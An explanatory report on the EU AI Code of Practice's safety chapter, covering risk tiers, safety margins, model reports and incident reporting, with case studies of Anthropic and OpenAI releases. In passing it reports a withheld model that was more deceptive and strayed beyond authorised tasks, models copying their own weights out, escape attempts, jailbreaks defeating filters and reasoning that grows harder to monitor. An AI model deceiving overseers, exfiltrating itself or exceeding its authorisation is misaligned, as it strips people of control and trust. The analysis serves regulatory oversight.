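To make its risk tiers for cyber offence measurable, a provider might start tier 1 where a model breaks into a poorly defended practice network in half of its attempts, and tier 2 where it breaks into a well-defended one equally often.

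The unreached tier means that the provider already has a rule for a more capable model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The April 2025 document has no higher level for a model more capable than Astra. OpenAI was already rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. To satisfy Measure 4.1, OpenAI needs a cybersecurity tier that Astra has not reached, either in the new version or in the Framework it gives the AI Office.

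A provider may use criteria other than tiers only if tiers don't suit the risk and it isn't one of the four specified risks. Loss of control is one of the four, so it needs capability tiers. This is slightly awkward because the danger also depends on whether the model tends to disobey.

The provider must then describe how it uses the tiers to reach a decision. It might accept a model in tier 2 if certain filters are in place, and reject any model in tier 3. It must also justify why this method "ensures" that the risks are acceptable, which is partly circular because the Code never defines "acceptable". A provider could avoid this problem by stating how much harm it would tolerate, such as a 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs €1 billion, but the Code doesn't require this.

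Finally, the provider must find the overall risk acceptable, as well as each separate risk. Suppose it estimates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four specified risks. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.9% (1 − 0.99^4). A provider that accepts 1% but not 3.9% would have to reject the model, even though it passes all four individual checks.

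### How large should the safety margin be?

The safety margin has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

- the sources of the risk, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments were wrong in the past;
- the mitigations, for example because attackers get around them.

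The Code gives no formula for combining sources of uncertainty, and the choice of formula can decide the outcome. In an invented example, a risk tier starts at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a model scores 38%. The statistical error is 4 points. The provider's earlier tests understated its models by about 8 points, and it expects better tools to add 5 points in the coming months. Adding all three to the score gives 55%, so the provider would treat the model as having reached the tier. If it instead treated the three figures as independent random errors, it would add the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 10 points, and the model would stay below the tier at 48%.

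Simple addition seems easier to defend, because weak testing and better tools both push the true figure up and so can't cancel each other out. But the Code only requires the margin to be "appropriate", so a provider could put either method in its Framework.

Mitigations need their own safety margin because they can become less effective after testing. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in testing but only 90% after somebody publishes a new jailbreak, ten times as many get through.

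Companies unsure whether a model has reached a risk tier have often treated it as if it had. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company chose a "wider safety margin" for its safeguard classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) because the model had become better at hacking. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work.

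In the same document, Anthropic raises its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It still released the model. A higher risk estimate changes the decision only if it exceeds a threshold that the company has set.

### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk with tiers, the provider must include in its Framework a forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by March 2027 and a 50% chance by December 2027. The provider must explain its assumptions, and it may use surveys or forecasts produced jointly with other companies. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section for these forecasts in a template framework based mainly on the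 Code.

A forecast gives the provider time to build safeguards and gives the AI Office notice of what is coming. To be useful, it has to come well before the test results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed this two weeks later. Two weeks would be very little time to develop new defences from scratch.

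### What happens if a risk is not acceptable?

Under Measure 4.2, a provider that doesn't find the risks acceptable, or can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a provider might have to pause training if the unfinished model could break out of its test environment.

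A provider can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If it has published the weights, it can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies that other people have made. For such a model, almost all the protection has to come from the decision before release.

### Making the model safer

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that hold up against deliberate attacks and suit the way the provider releases the model. The Code lists eight kinds as examples. Several are already common:

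- The provider filters the training data.
- It trains the model to refuse certain requests.
- It monitors and filters what goes into and comes out of the model.
- It gives vetted users access first, or gives them a less restricted version.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a combination of filtering and restricted access. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public in June with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic initially released it to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure.

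OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Filters can also block harmless requests. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). One of the Code's recitals is favorable to this sort of change, describing targeted methods that preserve useful abilities, such as biomedical ones, as an advance in the state of the art. But if a company's reason for accepting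 a risk depends on a filter, it has to check whether that reason still holds after loosening the filter. The share of blocks removed isn't enough to show this, because a few of those blocks may have stopped harmful requests.

### Protecting the model from theft

Anyone who steals the weights can remove most of these mitigations. Commitment 6 therefore requires the provider to set a Security Goal specifying which attackers it intends to keep out.

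The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state. The glossary describes a reference attacker with the following resources:

- roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- several months to work on the operation;
- a budget of up to €1 million for it;
- major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no prior access to the company.

If the operation takes five months, the budget comes to €20,000 per person per month. That would suit a well-funded criminal group. A government could spend far more, and the Code mentions state attackers only indirectly, by requiring the goal to cover "other expected threat actors". A leading AI company would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect state attackers. The definition may also become outdated, since it is based on headcount and budget, and ten people with good AI tools can attempt much more than ten without them.

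The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies and the model itself, which might copy its own weights out of the company.

Appendix 4 lists the measures the provider must take to meet the goal. It must encrypt stored weights, keep a register of every device that holds them, run background checks on people who could reach them and confine models to sandboxes (isolated computing environments). A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. The commitment does not apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal it.

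### Who decides?

Commitment 8 requires the provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The Code presumes that a company has assigned them properly if it adopts the following arrangement, as appropriate for its risks:

| Responsibility | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products, who can delegate parts of it |
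| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance that the system works | A suitable party such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

Commitment 8 separates the executive who assesses a risk from the one who wants to launch the product, though small companies can use a simpler version. It doesn't specify who makes the release decision or give the risk officer a veto. A chief executive could therefore overrule the risk officer, but the company would have to explain in its Model Report how it made the decision.

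The company also has to give the people responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities.

A reorganisation can make it hard to tell from outside whether a company still meets these requirements. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. The Code doesn't require a separate team, so it matters more who now does the work and whether they have enough resources and independence.

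The European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8 recommends priorities for implementing each of its three measures. It also provides a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification. The recommendations are based on good practice in other safety-critical industries and on a legal analysis that applies two principles of EU law: proportionality, under which a burden should match its purpose, and *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. Under these principles, a company with 40 employees presumably wouldn't need an audit department, but a risk officer who never saw the test results would be inadequate at a company of any size.

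Outsiders already grade companies on similar points. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions involving risk.

### Three companies' tiers for biological weapons

Many companies had safety frameworks before the Code applied to them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. The table compares how three signatories treat the risk of biological weapons. It uses Anthropic's 2026 system card, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

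| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | High: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known threat | CBRN uplift 1: the model helps people with low to moderate resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
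| Higher tier | CB-2: the model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Critical: the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without people | None |
| Evidence | Tests before release, followed by an overall judgement | Automated tests, backed by more detailed studies | Early-warning tests that raise an alert before a model reaches the tier |
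| Response | At CB-1, safeguards on the public version and a less restricted version for vetted users | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | Internal approval of a written safety case before general release, plus protection of the weights |

Anthropic and OpenAI set the lower threshold at nearly the same level. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to the harm that would result, so its staff also have to estimate how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. A model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's, even if all three agreed on what it can do.

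*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that the underlying evaluations are also hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how such tiers work in practice. The company released the model on 9 November 2026 after judging that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. In the terms of Commitment 4, the decision went roughly like this:

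1. Anthropic compared the model with its tiers. It had already placed the previous version, Mythos 5.1, in CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2.
2. It applied safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2.
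3. It accepted the remaining risk and released both versions.

The judgement about CB-2 is the hardest to check. A tester can count how many laboratory questions a model answers correctly, but there is no obvious score at which it "functionally" replaces a rare expert. It's debatable whether such a tier is measurable in the sense of Measure 4.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company's conclusion but doubted that its tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. This doubt is a good argument for a wide safety margin, because Anthropic may already have released a model that has reached CB-2 by the time it has clear proof.

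The two versions also need different justifications, because the risk from Fable 5.2 depends mainly on whether people can get around the filters, while the risk from Mythos 5.2 depends largely on how well Anthropic has vetted its customers and how well they protect their accounts. Suppose 1,000 organisations have access and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting in someone with bad intentions. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). Most of those intruders would never build a weapon, but a risk that is tiny for each customer can still be significant for the whole programme. GovAI notes that evaluations have paid less consistent attention to such trusted access programmes than to ordinary releases, and makes them one of its priorities.

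### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

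Measure 4.2 requires this when a provider finds a risk unacceptable, and OpenAI has signed the Code. In July it had also explained how its safety work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But the case is not evidence that the Code influenced OpenAI, although it may have. Nothing public seems to link the decision to the Code, Jain referred to the company's own standards, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell a model that exceeds its instructions.

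The case reveals a weakness of tiers based only on capabilities. The reported problems concerned what GPT-6.1 Astra tended to do, and a better-behaved model with the same abilities would have been placed in the same tier. Measure 4.1 allows providers to include propensities in their tiers but doesn't require it. A Framework that left them out would miss much of the risk of loss of control.

### Should companies set their own limits?

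The obvious objection is that the company deciding how much risk the public should bear also profits from releasing the model. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that the AI Office is enforcing the rules using definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. In the UK, a parliamentary committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), lists defining harms and acceptable risks first among ten regulatory gaps.

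Competition makes the problem worse. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Measure 4.2 contains no such exception. A signatory could try to write one into its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify treating a risk as acceptable because another company is taking it too.

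One reply is that written criteria are better than none. CSET noted in July 2025 that acceptable risk thresholds appeared to be "almost universally undefined" at AI companies. AIGI (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, argues that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. It also gives critics something specific to attack.

Setting tiers in advance, which CSET saw as a safeguard, has become less protective because companies revise the tiers. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 in the following three months. OpenAI was rewriting its framework as Astra approached the Critical level. Neither change necessarily loosened the rules, and a company should improve a badly defined threshold. But the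 AI Office has to check whether each revision loosens or tightens the threshold.

A third argument is that regulators can't yet set a sensible limit. A legal maximum such as a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe would mean little while estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. This argument is convincing for limits on probability but much less so for limits on capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have independently published almost the same lower tier for biological weapons, so the AI Office could plausibly propose a common version and ask every provider to report against it. Providers could still choose different safeguards. Martino Lena proposes a more modest step, a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible but leave those choices to them.

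## What must a provider report to the AI Office, and what must it publish?

Because companies set their own limits on risk, the AI Office has to see how they apply those limits. Signatories therefore send it a Model Report on each model, report serious incidents and keep further records for inspection, but they have to publish much less.

### What goes into the Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the European Commission's text set out the contents.

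| Contents | What the AI Office can check |
|---|---|
| Description of the model, its uses and its versions (7.1) | Whether the provider tested the versions that customers get |
| Model specification, including the system prompt (7.1) | Whether harmful behaviour breaks the provider's own rules or follows from them |
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Whether the decision follows from the criteria in the Framework |
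| Risk estimates with mitigations, compared with the fully elicited model (7.3) | How much of the provider's case depends on its safeguards |
| All relevant evaluation results, with methods and samples (7.3) | Whether the scores mean what the provider claims |
| Safety and security mitigations (7.3) | Whether they fit the risks and the Security Goal |
| Plans for the next six months (7.3) | Whether new safeguards will be ready in time |
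| External reports (7.4) | Whether independent testers agree with the provider |
| Changes to the wider risk landscape (7.5) | Whether other companies' models may soon become riskier too |

The model specification describes how the provider wants the model to behave, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse to help. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. If a model hides a mistake from the engineers who supervise it even though the specification requires honesty, the training has failed. But the specification itself may be the problem if it puts finishing the task above everything else.

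The provider must also disclose whether it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This helps in judging the risk of loss of control, because a model that grades its successor's safety tests could miss problems the two models share.

The reasons for proceeding include the safety margin, how the provider reached its decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, the justification might no longer hold if filters stop fewer than 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. If a new jailbreak pushed the figure below 99%, the AI Office could cite the provider's own condition when asking for a new assessment. A vague condition such as "the threat environment changes significantly" would be nearly useless, so the AI Office should object to such conditions when it receives the report.

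The AI Office can use the comparison with the fully elicited model to decide what to examine first. Suppose a provider estimates a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack with its filters in place, and 5% if attackers can use everything the model is capable of. The provider's safety case then depends almost entirely on the filters, so the AI Office should first ask how hard the testers tried to get past them. If the two figures were 0.1% and 0.12%, the filters would make little difference, and the AI Office would do better to examine the capability tests.

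For each relevant evaluation, the provider must explain the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops it from picking flattering examples. But if the provider scored 10% of the runs wrongly, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of those runs (1 − 0.9^5), compared with 99.5% for fifty samples. The AI Office can ask for more, and probably should when a release depends heavily on one test. The provider must also include any other transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

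The provider must also submit reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. It must justify its choice of external evaluator, or explain which exception applied if none tested the model. It must also describe the access and resources it gave external evaluators, or arrange for them to give the AI Office this information directly.

The six-month plans cover the techniques the provider intends to use to develop the model further, including the use of other AI models, and how future models may differ. Under one of the Code's recitals, this information is subject to change, so the plans are not commitments.

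The section on the risk landscape has a wider purpose than the rest of the report. Its examples include more efficient designs, better ways to train a model across many sites, and chains of thought that are harder for humans to read. If three companies reported harder-to-read chains of thought in the same year, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt any safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning, including at a fourth company.

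### How much the public gets

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the signatory. For an American company, this exception could matter most for tests of nuclear weapons risks, which may involve classified information.

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the mitigations at a high level. The measure doesn't expressly require the summary to include the detailed justification for accepting the risk, and it sets no deadline for publication.

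The provider makes the first judgement about what is necessary to publish. The Code tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours publication. Hospitals and software companies need to know that a model can find flaws in their systems before they can prepare for it, and outside researchers need to know about a test before they can point out problems with it. A provider could argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report, but that reading would leave the measure with almost no effect.

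Measure 10.1 also requires the provider to keep detailed, up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. The provider must retain these for at least ten years after release and supply them if the AI Office requests them. It must also keep track of its key decisions and of why it chose a particular method as best practice or state of the art, though it may wait for a request before compiling this information. These records would let the AI Office check years later whether a provider had good grounds for a claim when it made it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

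### Reporting serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, the deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm to which the model directly or indirectly led.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
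| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonably likely causal link is enough, so the provider can't wait for proof, although the Code allows delays in exceptional circumstances. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than for a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and a quick warning could help other victims.

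The initial report describes the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later. While the incident is unresolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, which in the Code means that the provider has adopted corrective measures.

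Suppose a provider learns on 1 September 2027 that attackers used its model to destroy part of a power grid. If it submits the initial report on the last permitted day, 3 September, the first update is due by 1 October. If it adopts its corrective measures on 20 October, the final report is due by 19 December. The provider must then keep its documentation for at least five years.

The European Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

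Providers also have to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and tell users and other companies about any direct channels for reporting problems. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, since the provider has no record of what people do with their own copies.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the deadlines might work. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its own models' role on 21 July (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If OpenAI had learned of that role on 16 July, its initial report would have been due on 21 July, the same day as its public disclosure. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. They conclude that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but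 that future ones may not be.

The definitions give some grounds for that worry. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, and the Act's definition takes priority if the two conflict. A breach that seriously damaged property would still count, but a model copying its own weights to an outside server might not if it did nothing else, even though the AI Office would want to know about it.

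Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, have no separate reporting deadline. If a provider stops its model halfway through an escape attempt, it may have to reassess the model and update the Model Report, but it doesn't have to file an incident report within five days. Once a serious incident has caused harm, the provider must include in its reporting any patterns of near misses that are likely to be connected.

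### OpenAI's account of its own practice

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, describes how the company's work supports the Code. Its examples include tests before release, system cards (public safety documents that accompany a model), outside testers, the public Model Spec (which describes how OpenAI's models should behave), and work with American and British government testing institutes.

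The July account refers to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May, rather than going through the Code's measures one by one. The May document is a public summary of the full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office, and it also serves as the company's framework under California law. It treats the Model Report, which records the results of the risk assessment, as separate from the system card. OpenAI publishes details from that assessment in system cards or other reports.

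The public summary seems to fall short of the Code on harmful manipulation. The Code requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm for all four specified risks, as well as monitoring after release. OpenAI gives estimates for the other three risks, but describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release is a better response to influence operations than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, since a campaign's success depends on how many people it reaches, but the Code doesn't let monitoring replace the estimate.

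The summary also describes a broader exception to six-monthly updates than the Code allows. OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed", whereas the Code's exception requires unchanged capabilities, propensities and affordances. A model that became more deceptive but no more capable could therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception but not for the Code's.

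Like OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the May document has no cyber tier above the one Astra reached. It applies the assessment process to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight. An internal-only model had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, so the AI Office should find out which cases those are.

All of this concerns a public summary. The unredacted Framework may contain stricter rules, and the AI Office can check whether it does.

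### What OpenAI has published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. The table lists items that the Code requires in a Model Report and compares them with this card and OpenAI's other public statements on the model.

| Required in the Model Report | Published? |
|---|---|
| Model specification | Yes, in the general Model Spec |
| Evaluation results | Yes, including tests of hacking and alignment |
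| How the provider scored the tests | Yes, including how it counted refusals |
| Safety mitigations | Yes, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour |
| Reasons for proceeding | At least in part: OpenAI treats the model's alignment as the main safeguard |
| Conditions that would undermine those reasons | At least one: a further loss of the ability to monitor the model's reasoning |
| Changes to the risk landscape | Yes: the model's reasoning became harder to monitor |
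| Changelog for updates | Yes |

Some of this is quite detailed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. Starting from an ordinary account, Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

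The treatment of refusals shows why the report has to explain how tests were scored. Astra sometimes refused a dangerous task during a capability test, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena describes this as a choice about which error to prefer. A model that completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30 would score 70% on OpenAI's method and 40% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one for a capability test, but a reader who didn't know about it could easily draw the wrong conclusion when comparing Astra with another company's model.

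The disclosure about monitoring shows what Measure 7.5 is for, because the Code lists less legible reasoning as an example of a change in the risk landscape. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would not accept a further loss. For that statement to work as a condition under Measure 7.2, the Model Report would have to define how OpenAI measures the loss and how much would be too much.

On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section. It clarified which tests it had built after training, and added that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting. A changelog makes such corrections easy to find.

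Measure 10.2 doesn't require a public summary to include the random samples or the six-month plans, so a company can leave both out of its system card and still comply with the Code.

### What outsiders cannot see

Some companies disclose much more to outsiders than others. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on information sharing. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, xAI a D and Mistral a D-. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, got a D+, better than xAI and Mistral, which have both signed the Safety and Security chapter. The grades don't measure compliance with the Code, so Mistral could have sent the AI Office an excellent Model Report despite its low grade.

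Anthropic has not disclosed the architecture, parameter count, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A Model Report must describe the architecture, training method and data at a high level, so the AI Office should know more about these models than their users do.

A Model Report must also describe all the safety mitigations, including ones that users don't notice. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises one such mitigation, a background measure that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. It adds that Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, which can inflate test scores.

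A published conclusion sometimes depends on an assessment of another model. The system card for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model shows no new worrying alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Checking this argument requires the evidence on both models, and only the AI Office can ask for the unpublished part.

Outsiders often can't find out why a company made a decision either. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. A provider must explain its choice of external evaluators in the Model Report, but need not do so in the public summary.

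The Code doesn't require anyone to publish serious incident reports. The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in because the developer and the victim disclosed it. If both had kept quiet, the AI Office could have received every report on time without the public knowing anything had happened.

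## When may a provider do less than the full assessment?

A provider may skip some of the Code's duties for a new model if the model is about as safe as an older one that already counts as safe. Appendix 2 of the European Commission's text sets out the conditions. The provider still goes through all four steps of the full assessment, but it doesn't need outside testers and has less to report. The Code also has lighter rules for smaller companies and for models weaker than a downloadable one.

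### Which models can serve as the reference?

The provider first needs a safe reference model, which has to meet three conditions:

1. It came onto the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025, or it has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The provider knows enough about it, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations.
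3. The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model from before July 2025 can meet the first condition even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. In the statement that accompanies the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, the chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. All three could therefore qualify, but they are useful mainly as references for a company's smaller and cheaper models, because a new flagship model will be far more capable.

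The Code assumes that a provider knows enough about its own models. It makes the same assumption about another company's model only if the provider has everything needed for a full assessment of that model, including the weights. Downloading the weights isn't enough, because they don't come with the training data or the developer's test results. Most reference models will probably be the provider's own.

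### When is a new model similarly safe?

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more conditions:

1. After identifying the systemic risks, the provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
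3. The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

A new model can therefore match the reference model's scores and still fail the third condition. Suppose a company keeps its reference model on its own servers, behind filters, and then publishes the weights of a new model with identical scores. The new model would fail the condition for any risk that the filters were reducing.

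The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk. A new model that is better at programming but no better at biology might be similarly safe with respect to CBRN weapons but not cyber offence. The comparison also covers only one version of each model, so a provider that sells one version with web browsing and one without can't assume that the result for one applies to the other.

The provider must also include a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

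### What falls away, and what stays?

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | For each risk where the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For each risk where the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Six-monthly update of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer, presumably for every identified risk |
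| Public summary of the Framework | If all the provider's models are similarly safe or safer |

The last exemption will rarely apply, because a provider's own reference model has normally gone through the full assessment. It could apply to a company that has retired its reference model or uses another company's.

The provider must still do the rest of the assessment. It has to search for systemic risks and write scenarios for them, because otherwise it cannot know whether the new model's scenarios differ. It also has to test the model itself, estimate each risk, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and monitor the model after release. In the Model Report, it must justify how both models meet their conditions.

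METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (November 2025 version) goes further and lets a company run "lighter-touch evaluations" on such models and simplify its reporting. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly allow either, but it mentions "reduced" parts of the full assessment, and one of the recitals ties the level of scrutiny to the level of risk. A provider therefore has some basis for doing less internal testing. It would have to defend the cuts as proportionate, and it couldn't rely on METR's template for that, because the template warns that it may not fully comply with the Code.

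### Can small increases add up?

In this invented example, a provider releases five models, each slightly better at hacking than the last. It has good evidence that a rise of up to 5 points on its hacking benchmark doesn't materially increase the risk. Model A has been through the full assessment, including external evaluation.

| Model | Score | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the last model that outsiders tested | External evaluation needed? |
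|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | – | – | Yes |
| B | 53 | 3 | 3 (over A) | No |
| C | 56 | 3 | 6 (over A) | Yes |
| D | 59 | 3 | 3 (over C) | No |
| E | 62 | 3 | 6 (over C) | Yes |

The last column is based on the assumption that B and D can't serve as references. If they could, the provider would compare each model with the one before it and find a rise of 3 points every time. No outsider would then have to test B, C, D or E for this risk, even though E is 12 points above A.

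The Code doesn't expressly rule out such a chain, but its wording suggests it isn't allowed. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, Appendix 2 requires the provider to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for any model that relied on it. This implies that a model like B hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't be a reference model.

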